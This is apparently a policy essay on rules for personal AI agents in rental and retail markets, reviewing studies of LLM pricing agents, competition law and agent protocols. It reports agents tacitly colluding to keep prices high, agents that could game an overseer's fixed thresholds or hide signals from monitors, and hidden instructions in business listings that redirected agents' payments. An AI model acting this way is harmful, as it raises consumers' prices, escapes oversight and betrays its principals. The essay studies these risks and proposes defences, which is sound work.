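When Tran and Yu tried this with GPT-5.2, the rival matched a 10% price cut in full. A seller interested only in immediate profit would have matched about 37% of it. Yet only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profits were not reliably above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report that their own findings hold with GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter and varied widely, so eight are too few to establish how common high prices are with this model.

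Tran and Yu also trained a very small model against two kinds of scripted rival. One copied the agent's last price, and the other kept undercutting the agent unless it started a price war. Both kinds of training could produce agents that, when paired with copies of themselves, charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But agents trained against the copying rival ignored a 10% price cut, so a seller could gain by undercutting them. Agents trained against the undercutting rival learned to match cuts, though nobody had trained them to form a cartel. In four of nine training runs, this matching made a 10% cut unprofitable, which helped protect the high prices.

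Buyers pay the same in both cases. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. That is a good reason to monitor prices, but the process still affects the remedy. In the first case, a single seller willing to cut its price could end the high prices, while in the second, its rival would punish it for the cut.

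### Which agents keep prices high

Keppo and colleagues examined how differences between sellers affect prices. They mostly used a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs for each arrangement. They instructed the "patient" agents to value future profits.

| Sellers in the market | Average price compared with the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% higher |
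| One patient agent and one that wants immediate profit | 10% higher |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% higher |
| Three patient agents | 36% higher |
| Four patient agents | 11% higher |
| Five patient agents | 3% higher |

In the third row, hiding one seller's past prices from the other removed most of the increase, which supports the worry about landlords who pool rents. The last rows suggest that a market with many sellers is safer, but that depends on the model.

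Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured on average 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing sellers, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. Sellers using GPT-5 nano earned less than they would have by competing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly price on average and many customers bought nothing.

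Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini sellers captured 92% of the extra profit, more than markets with only Claude or only Gemini sellers. Gemini always opened with the highest price, and the other models tended to settle slightly below it and take more of the sales. Gemini's opening price therefore helped Claude and DeepSeek, which both earned more than Gemini in mixed markets. A rule that punished only the first seller to raise prices could miss the sellers that gained the most.

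What an agent sees can matter as much as which model it runs on. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents that set prices for sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price each round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries and updated their strategy every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The researchers conclude that auditors need to examine how a company has deployed an agent as well as its model and instructions. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

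These simulations show that agents can arrive at high prices without being told to or messaging each other, but not how often deployed agents do. The simulated customers follow a formula, and the same few sellers compete hundreds of times, usually with no newcomer to undercut them. Dana and Ms Hale may negotiate only once, in private and in ordinary language. The results apply more directly to a few large landlords whose agents reset advertised rents every week. Tran and Yu warn against treating their mostly reassuring results as evidence that deployed systems are safe.

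There is some evidence from real markets, but it concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

### An institution for agents

If agents can collude without instructions, changing their instructions may not be enough. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose changing the environment in which agents act, so that breaking the rules stops paying. Their proposal doesn't depend on agents having good motives. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper with the same main title, built a version for simulated markets. It works like this:

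1. Before trading starts, the institution publishes a fixed, machine-readable record of the statuses a company can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. The record also sets out what can move a company from one status to another.
2. After each round, an automated overseer checks public data for signs of collusion, such as companies changing their output together or one company dominating a product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
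3. If the evidence crosses a threshold, a second program checks that the record permits a sanction, applies it and adds it to a log that nobody can rewrite.
4. Sanctions start with a warning. Fines then rise from 35% to 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and suspension is the last resort.
5. Companies can return to good standing when a sanction expires or when their behaviour improves.

The agents see their current status each round and can still choose how much to produce. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the aim as *pS* ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is what a company gains from colluding in one round, *p* is the chance that the overseer acts, and *S* is the expected loss if it does. If colluding earns an extra £100 and the overseer acts one time in four, the expected loss must be at least £400.

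They tested this in a Cournot market, in which companies choose quantities and the total determines the price. Two companies sold the same two products and could collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product largely to the other. The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and were paired with agents using the same model or a different one. There were 90 runs under each set of rules.

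| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| A written ban on collusion | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Public record, overseer and sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The improvement appeared in all six pairings, but the test favours the institution because the researchers measured collusion by how concentrated and specialised production was, and the overseer fined companies for much the same things. Agents that learned to stay below the thresholds would have appeared less collusive even if they had found another way to keep prices up. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines. The prices buyers paid, or Tran and Yu's forced price cuts, would have been a more independent check.

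### Whether a written ban is enough

The written ban made no reliable difference in the Cournot test, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it. Keppo and colleagues got the opposite result with the same model in their pricing market. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, but with a simple instruction to avoid collusion they charged 29% less. Perhaps the model recognises matching a rival's high price as collusion more easily than it recognises leaving a product to the other company. Keppo and colleagues ran each arrangement only five times. They also point out that companies may have little reason to add such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to check it.

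In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues more cheaply, using DeepSeek-V3.1, and found that a written warning reduced excessive prices but did not eliminate them. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them further. Garra calls this evidence preliminary. Together, the tests suggest that a baseline standard should include a written ban but not rely on it.

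### Where the law looks for an agreement

American competition law generally prohibits agreements that restrain trade, such as two landlords agreeing on a rent by email. It usually doesn't prohibit landlords from independently noticing that neither gains from cutting rents. European and British law also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination, but still requires some contact between the companies. The agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues had no contact except through their prices. European and British competition law applies to businesses, so a pact between Dana and Piotr over a home to live in would probably fall outside it.

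A court has more evidence to consider when competitors share pricing software. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords supplied unpublished data about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' unpublished data to set current rents, and any such data used for training would have to be at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. In a separate class action by renters, more than two dozen property companies agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million in total.

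California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to all industries. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. A complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes it easier to bring a case, but the main prohibition still requires a conspiracy.

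New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, goes further but covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows the recommendations counts as having agreed with the other landlords not to compete. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts lawful speech.

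Suppose Ms Hale and the company with 5,000 flats use the same provider's agent. If the provider combined their rent data and used it to advise them both, New York's approach would probably apply. If two separate instances of the agent only read public listings and gradually stopped undercutting each other, that approach would be much harder to apply, even though renters might pay just as much. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US antitrust enforcement official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so a company still has reason to find out what its agent is doing.

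### What a baseline standard could require

A standard could require agents to log their messages to one another. An investigator could then find the offer to withdraw from the bidding and trace it to Dana's agent or Piotr's. The logs would contain both renters' limits, so they should stay sealed unless there is a complaint. Message logs would not reveal coordination through prices alone. Pierucci and colleagues also warn that agents could hide signals in ordinary product descriptions or in the timing of their actions. For agents that set prices repeatedly, the log should therefore also record what the agent saw and which model and instructions it used. An auditor could then recreate the agent in a simulated market, force a rival to cut its price and see how the agent responds.

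Limits on shared pricing data need more care. A simple rule would bar an agent from using another bidder's unpublished limit or a competing seller's unpublished current prices. Extending the one-year delay in the RealPage settlement to everyone would also stop the association from telling Dana that the flat upstairs went for £1,340 in the spring. Publishing every rent would treat both sides equally, but it could help landlords monitor one another's prices. In 1993, Danish authorities began publishing the prices buyers actually paid for concrete, and average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, according to the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard. The delay should therefore apply to groups of competing sellers, while a tenants' association should be able to share the rents on signed leases with its members.

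A ban on coordination needs an exception for authorised collective bargaining, because otherwise an agent might refuse to help forty tenants negotiate together with their landlord. At the start of negotiations, the tenants' association's agent could give the landlord a credential showing whom it represents and which law or public body permits it to bargain for them. Members would have to join knowingly and be free to leave. The permission has to come from outside the group, because otherwise landlords could also form an association, announce it openly and claim they were only bargaining together.

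## Whether the standard should guarantee everyone a capable agent

Even if every agent follows the rules discussed so far, and none of them lies, fixes bids or plants hidden instructions, a more skilled agent can still get its user a better deal. Suppose Dana is the only applicant for Ms Hale's flat, and any rent between £1,300 and £1,450 a month would suit them both. A skilled agent might get Dana the flat for £1,310, while a clumsy one might settle at £1,440, a difference of £1,560 over a year.

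People who want agents on equal terms could want any of three things. Equal conduct rules hold every agent to the same prohibitions. A minimum capability ensures that everyone's agent can do its job reasonably well, even if some people have better ones. Equal capability means that nobody's agent is better than anyone else's.

Holding every agent to the same conduct rules can still leave results very unequal, because the rules limit how an agent may negotiate but don't make it any better at negotiating. Honest agents can differ in how well they know local rents or how soon they give way. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences into availability, quality and quantity. Availability includes whether a person can afford an agent and knows how to use it. Quantity matters because someone with many agents can pursue a task in several ways at once. The company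 with 5,000 flats could assign an agent to each flat and use others to study what renters accept, while Dana has only one agent.

### Project Deal

The best evidence from real people trading real belongings comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office, gave each a $100 budget, and had its Claude models buy and sell for them for a week.

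Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without consulting anyone, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

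Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The participants didn't know about this difference or which market was the real one. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

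In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was only $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

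The participants don't seem to have noticed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. This sample is too small to show whether participants could tell the difference. They could at least compare the results of all four markets, while Dana will see only one rent.

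Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was about $1 and could easily have been chance. Buyers who asked for tough bargaining didn't pay less. This suggests that people with a weaker model couldn't make up for it with tougher instructions, although Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's instructions affected results.

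The experiment has clear limits. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading small items with colleagues they would see again, and one of them asked his agent not to come across as "a haggler". A landlord with a financial interest in the result might exploit a weak agent much more than a colleague would. Both models came from the same family. Anthropic also acknowledges that the price differences may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities as well as at bargaining.

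### Unequal agents in larger tests

Simulations can cover many more models and higher prices. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, compiled a list of 100 real products, including cars, electronics and homes, and had nine models bargain over a sample of them. They gave the buyer's agent the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost.

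Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weaker agent, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Sellers with a weak agent received 9.5% less on average than in deals between two strong agents, and 14% less in the worst case. Buyers with a weak agent paid up to 2% more. If Dana paid 2% more than £1,350 a month, she would spend an extra £324 over a year. Ms Hale could lose more, since a weak agent hurt sellers more than buyers in this test. An individual landlord may therefore need a capable agent at least as much as a renter does.

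Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with haggling. The smallest Qwen model exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Even capable agents tended to bargain less when they had more to spend. Dana might therefore get a lower rent by telling her agent her limit is £1,400, but she could then lose a flat she would have taken at £1,450.

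These models are old, and Zhu and colleagues calculated the losses from only 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing. But the results fit those of Project Deal, where better models also helped both buyers and sellers.

An agent can also fail its user before any bargaining starts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and placed orders. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. One small open model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes stopped before paying or bought without comparing the options.

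Bansal and colleagues then let businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Some businesses invented awards, and others hid instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. But all the models, including Sonnet 4.5, favoured the first proposal they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and in some tests Sonnet 4.5 never chose any other. If tenants' agents did the same, the company with 5,000 flats could win tenants by answering within a second, while Ms Hale was still at work.

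The businesses and customers were synthetic, and a newer model might wait longer for offers. Still, the test shows that a model can be excellent at one part of the job and poor at another, so a single capability score could mislead people who rely on it.

### Equal models, unequal results

Newer research complicates the idea that the better model wins. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't.

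Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept about 62% of the gain from the deal when it sold to another GPT-5.2, while the weaker GPT-5 mini kept only 48% when selling to the same buyer. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the flagships of the other two companies, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Liang and Xu conclude that the advantage better models had in Project Deal doesn't reliably carry over to models from different companies.

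Giving both sides the same model didn't lead to an equal split either. The buyer got 91% of the gain when Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, but only 38% when GPT-5.2 did. A law that gave Dana and Ms Hale identical agents could therefore favour one of them heavily, depending on the model.

The result depended most on how much each side lost by waiting. In one set of tests, buyers got about 67% of the gain when the seller lost much more from delay, and about 26% when the buyer did. This is a problem for renters, because even a perfect agent can't remove that difference. Dana may have to leave her current home at the end of the month, but a company with 5,000 flats can easily leave one empty for a few weeks.

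Knowing what the other side wants may help less than expected. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents with information about the other side's preferences understood it accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. Opening offers strongly affected the final agreements. An agent could therefore understand Ms Hale well and still get Dana a poor rent by opening too high.

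These results weaken the case for equal capability. It would be hard to achieve, because someone would have to hold back the best agents or give everyone access to them, and it still wouldn't equalise outcomes. A minimum is easier to justify. Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the flagships. A mid-range agent may get Dana a smaller share of the gain than the best agent would, but it is far less likely than a weak one to accept a deal that leaves her worse off than no deal.

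### Krier's case for cheap bargaining

Capable agents could also let people settle conflicts that they now leave to governments or put up with. Krier's proposal builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal without regulation. In reality, the people affected have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, and this usually costs too much. Governments then impose general rules that can't take account of how much each person cares. Krier thinks agents could do most of this bargaining for pennies. If a child on Dana's street had asthma, for example, the family's agent could ask drivers of diesel lorries to pay for driving past, and a driver's agent could pay or choose another route.

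The same approach could bring the neighbours into Piotr's deal over holiday lets. Suppose the right to let the flat to holidaymakers is worth £100 a month to Piotr and would cost Ms Hale £20 in wear and tear. If each of the five other households in the building would accept the noise for £10 a month, Piotr can compensate everyone for £70 and still gain £30. If each wants £20, the total cost is £120 and the deal isn't worth making. Either way, the noise affects the decision, which it didn't when only Piotr's and Ms Hale's agents were negotiating.

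One household could hold up the deal by demanding £1,000. To prevent this, Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which members privately enter the least they would accept and software combines their answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members would do best to answer honestly, because an inflated figure could make the deal fail and wouldn't increase that member's own payment. His argument depends on the payment rule. In a club of five, one member's answer could noticeably raise the price for everyone, so members might still be tempted to exaggerate.

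A more serious problem is that people with less money have less bargaining power, even with excellent agents. If the neighbours started without a right to quiet, they would have to pay Piotr to give up the holiday lets. A pensioner who would want £20 a month to put up with the noise might have only £5 a month to spend preventing it. Krier accepts this and would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal vote instead of by bidding.

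To address unequal agents, Krier suggests that governments or charities could pay for basic agents for people on low incomes, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. Vouchers could let people choose among providers, and everyone could receive an allowance of computing power. Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. But spending more on a phone does little to improve it, whereas extra money can buy an agent more computing time or a hundred helpers.

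### Kulveit's objection

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that personal agents would protect individuals even if everyone had one. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, is concerned that people could slowly lose influence to companies and states as AI takes over work and decisions. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Companies and states will have AI agents too.
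2. Principals who spend more on computing power will have stronger agents, even if everyone has a minimum.
3. Today, companies also think with human brains, so an individual can sometimes outsmart one. This becomes much harder when the company uses a better AI model than the individual does.
4. Stronger agents will generally beat weaker ones in negotiations.
5. Even if all agents were equally strong, a company's agents could work together closely, while agents for people with different goals would find this difficult.
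6. Individuals may therefore lose influence relative to companies and states, even as their own agents improve.

The first step is hard to dispute, since large landlords already use software to set rents. The second is also likely, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to charge more for better planning and reliability, though they think a cheaper agent may be good enough for most everyday tasks if the gains from extra computing power taper off. In Dana's case, the company can also gain only so much from a better agent, because no agent can make hers pay £1,500 if it reliably refuses to pay more than £1,450.

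The third step makes today's situation sound more equal than it is. A renter dealing with a large landlord already faces trained staff with records of thousands of lettings. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers and brokers. They accept that agents may create new inequalities, but expect agents to reduce online platforms' power over their users. With an agent, Dana could therefore be better off than she is today, even against a stronger one. This doesn't refute Kulveit, who worries about what happens as companies' agents keep improving, but it does mean that taking away Dana's agent wouldn't help her.

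Kulveit calls the fourth step a bet and says researchers need a better theory of how differences in ability affect bargaining. The experiments mostly support him when the models come from one family, but Qwen3-Max, an advanced model, negotiated poorly. The experiments also test only single deals, so they reveal little about influence over laws or whole markets, which concerns him most.

The fifth step may be the strongest, because giving everyone a better agent doesn't solve the problem it raises. The company's agents all pursue high rents for the same owner and can share everything they learn, while Dana's and Piotr's agents may be competing for the same flat.

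### Rights, groups and public agents

There are three main replies to Kulveit. The first is that legal rights can protect people even when their agents bargain badly. If the law requires landlords to repair a broken boiler within a week, Dana doesn't need to negotiate for the repair, and the landlord's agent can't talk her agent out of it. She may still need help to enforce the right, but writing a complaint and keeping records takes less skill than winning a negotiation.

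Kulveit would probably welcome this reply, since he concludes that people need a state that aims to empower its citizens, and that personal agents help only at the margin. But powerful agents can also put pressure on legislatures. Sharp and colleagues warn that wealthy groups could use many agents to overwhelm public consultations. Rights therefore protect individuals only while those individuals have enough political influence to defend them.

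Groups can also pool their bargaining power. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly to name a joint price for a factory's extra pollution. A tenants' association could bargain jointly with a large landlord in a similar way, and it could afford a stronger agent than any one member. This works best for things all the members want, such as prompt repairs or a smaller annual increase. It does little for Dana and Piotr when they are bidding against each other. The group also needs legal permission to avoid becoming a cartel.

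Public provision most directly helps people who have no agent or a bad one. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that access to agents is a primary good in the philosopher John Rawls's sense, something people need whatever their aims in life. Justice would then require a minimum capability, so that everyone can actually use an agent of adequate quality, even if some people have better ones.

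A baseline standard can set a minimum quality for every agent on the market, but it can't give an agent to someone who has none. If the minimum is expensive to meet, it might end the free services that people on low incomes use. A quality requirement therefore needs either to come with public funding or to be cheap enough for free agents to meet.

The experiments suggest what an affordable minimum could cover. Testers could check that an agent:

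- refuses deals outside its principal's limits;
- keeps those limits confidential;
- compares several offers when time allows;
- ignores instructions planted by the other side.

Each of these is easier to test than overall bargaining skill. Ordinary software could also enforce the spending limit, so even a weak model couldn't break it.

Pattison and colleagues mention another remedy, using credentials to match agents of similar capability. That might work in an online market with thousands of small buyers and sellers. In lettings, however, Dana might lose access to all 5,000 of the company's flats because her agent was too weak to be matched with the company's. The company could use a weaker agent to deal with her, but it would have little reason to unless the law required it.

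### Four remedies for Dana

Suppose Dana uses a free AI agent to negotiate the rent on a flat with a company that owns 5,000 flats. Her agent agrees to £1,440, but a better agent could have got the same flat for £1,340. Four remedies might help her.

The standard could require Dana's provider to disclose which model represents her. This would give her information she can't get from the result, since £1,440 may look fair to her. But a model's name would tell most people very little, and even an expert couldn't judge Qwen3-Max's bargaining from its general ability. It would be more useful to tell her how the agent performs in standard tests and what similar flats have recently rented for. Only Dana should receive the test results, because the company could take advantage if it learned that her agent tends to give way early.

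A publicly funded agent could help Dana more, because she wouldn't have to choose between paying for a good agent and accepting a poor one. It could specialise in housing and use what it learned from thousands of tenancies. But Sharp and colleagues warn that a single public provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Where the government is also the landlord, it would have a conflict of interest, because the same public body could be responsible for both the tenant's agent and the landlord's. Vouchers would avoid both problems if Dana could choose among independent agents that met the minimum standard, although she would need the test results to choose well.

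A cooling-off period would let her cancel within, say, three days of her agent's agreement. This would work well against obvious mistakes, such as a flat on the wrong side of the city or a second copy of a snowboard. It would help less when the rent is too high, unless someone also showed her what similar flats cost. A landlord would lose about £138 if a £1,400-a-month flat stood empty for those three days, which matters more to Ms Hale than to the company. Renters' agents could also agree to several flats at once and cancel all but one, so the right might have to apply to only one flat at a time.

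Fixed terms would take some subjects out of the negotiation. The law could set a maximum deposit, a deadline for repairs and a minimum notice period, and make any agreement to waive them void. These terms would protect Dana even if her agent had no information about them, and they would also protect renters who have no agent. But they would rule out some bargains that both sides would want. Piotr, who is good with his hands, might happily do minor repairs in return for a lower rent, so the law would need to distinguish a dripping tap from a gas leak. Landlords might also raise rents to cover the cost of their new duties.

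Fixed terms suit whatever a tenant can't safely go without, such as heating or enough notice to find another home. They suit rent less well, because a fair rent varies from flat to flat and people disagree about it. Dana's rent would therefore still depend partly on her agent's skill. But if that agent met the minimum, the worst it could do is rent her a safe flat at £1,450, a price she was willing to pay.

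## Rules that companies set through protocols, payment networks and refusals of access

Even a capable agent can't help Dana if the company with 5,000 flats blocks it from the lettings website. Companies decide which agents may use their services, how those agents sign in and what they may do afterwards. They put these decisions into technical protocols, payment rules and terms of use, which already contain many of the rules for personal agents.

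### A visit under the Personal Agent Protocol

On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI agents for customer service, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". It covers how a personal agent finds a company, signs in for its user and carries out tasks there. According to the protocol's website, companies have until now had to either block an agent or let it sign in as the customer and do whatever the customer can. Poppy allows options in between, so a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking.

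Sierra published draft 0.1 on 9 October and version 1.0 on 13 November, only 38 days after the announcement. Suppose the company with 5,000 flats adopts the protocol. A visit by Dana's agent would go roughly like this:

1. The agent opens a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on the company's website. The file identifies the company and lists the ways to deal with it, such as a direct connection for software or a conversation with the company's own agent.
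2. The agent starts as a guest. Without signing in, it can search for two-bedroom flats or ask whether the company accepts pets.
3. To see Dana's application, the agent needs her to sign in. She can do this on the company's own page, so the agent never handles her password. If the company allows it, the agent can instead sign in with details she has already given it.
4. Dana chooses what the agent may do. Draft 0.1 offered only two permissions, one to read her account and one to change it. Under version 1.0, the company can define narrower ones, so she could let the agent book viewings but not edit her address.
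5. The company can require her approval for particular actions, such as paying a deposit.
6. The agent keeps its access until Dana or the company withdraws it.

This is much safer for Dana than handing over a password. Help Net Security adds that the protocol ties each session to one agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied the session token could not use it from another program.

Approval is less secure. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), an article from a Korean developers' community, lists signed approvals among the features still to come. Until they are added, the protocol gives the company no standard proof that Dana approved the deposit herself, but the company can contact her directly to confirm. With Descope's product, for example, an agent that finds a flight overnight can hold the fare, and the customer can approve the airline, times and total price by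 phone in the morning.

The continuous session may also reduce Dana's privacy. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* explains that a question asked before sign-in and a change made afterwards form part of the same visit. The protocol's website advertises this to companies as a way to understand customers' behaviour. This is convenient for someone returning a jacket. But suppose Dana's agent asks as a guest how soon she could move in, then signs in to negotiate. The company could connect the question to her name and conclude that she is in a hurry. To protect her bargaining position, the agent should therefore be as careful about what it asks before signing in as it is afterwards.

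### Who joined, and who can change the text

Genesys, Instinct, NiCE, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart backed the announcement. Three days later, Sierra named 35 more "design partners", including OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, noted in October that Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not on the lists. By mid-November, there were more than 100 partners.

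None of the launch partners is a consumer organisation, though they share some interests with users. Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI traffic, according to PYMNTS, and both shops and their customers benefit if a shop can tell an authorised agent from a thief. But the partners and users do not share an interest in which agents are admitted. The protocol lets users limit their own agents and lets companies choose which agents to admit, so a landlord could adopt Poppy in full and still exclude every agent that bargains well.

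Poppy's licence allows anyone to copy and adapt the text, but the website for draft 0.1 named no governing body and gave no rule for deciding on changes. In practice, partners have the most influence. PyTorchKR reports that version 1.0 includes corrections from five weeks of testing by design partners, and that Shopify helped write an extension for commerce. HealthEx (2026), a company that handles health records, announced that it would work with Sierra and the other partners to bring healthcare's requirements into the protocol. Nobody has an equivalent job of bringing in tenants' requirements.

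The right to copy the text gives outsiders limited power, because a protocol is useful only if other people use the same version. On 17 November, PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify shops and of Mercury, a banking service. All four still used version 0.4, so an agent built only for version 1.0, which is incompatible with it, could not use them. Whoever publishes the next version can therefore make everyone else update.

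A few large companies can also spread the protocol quickly. According to Sierra, every Shopify shop now publishes a Poppy file automatically, and Muse looks for one on every website it visits. Most shopkeepers and Muse users will probably welcome this, but they did not have to agree to it or even know about it.

The services already using the protocol vary in how much they let agents do. Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances, sort spending and request transfers, which go through only after passing the account's approval policy. Turkish Airlines lets an agent look up fares and find upgrades, and the customer approves before paying. Sierra also listed Synchrony, a financial company, but PyTorchKR points out that the announcement describes Synchrony as only exploring what agents could do.

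Poppy doesn't yet cover payments, though an approval-linked payment system is on its roadmap. Its rules on honesty go little further than requiring both sides of a conversation to state whether a person or an AI is speaking. It has no rules for how rival agents should treat each other. The protocol connects one user's agent to one company, so Dana's and Piotr's agents could agree to rig their bids without opening a Poppy session.

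### Proving who paid and who agreed

Several companies are working on payments, which Poppy leaves out. Card payments are traditionally based on the assumption that the cardholder placed the order. When an agent places it, the shop may need to know which agent it is dealing with and what the cardholder authorised.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which poppy.md attributes to Visa and Cloudflare, an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a shop. The shop can check the signature to confirm that the request comes from a recognised agent, but not whether the agent understood its user.

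Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, handles authorisation with signed statements called mandates. Dana could sign one that lets her agent pay a holding deposit of up to £300 on a flat near the hospital. The company could then check that a £250 deposit falls within the mandate. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which has a similar purpose, creates a record that links the user's instruction to the purchase.

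Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which let people log in without a password. The alliance's members are organisations, including technology companies, banks and card networks, and companies chair the working groups that draft its standards. The transfer gives Google's competitors, but not Dana, a say in AP2 that they wouldn't have if Google had kept it.

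| Effort | What it standardises | Who decides on the text | Users' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol | Finding a company, signing in and granting permissions | Sierra and Meta, with input from design partners | They choose their own agent's permissions |
| AP2 | Signed proof of what a user authorised | FIDO Alliance members | They sign mandates but have no vote |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Proof of an agent's identity | Visa, with Cloudflare as a partner | No vote |
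| Verifiable Intent | A record linking an instruction to a purchase | Mastercard | They give the instruction but have no vote |

Other protocols cover related tasks. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) compares Poppy with two shopping protocols, one from Google and its retail partners and one from OpenAI and Stripe. It also covers PACT, a protocol for customer consent that launched on the same day as Poppy. Instinct backs both. According to poppy.md, some of these efforts are likely to merge or fade.

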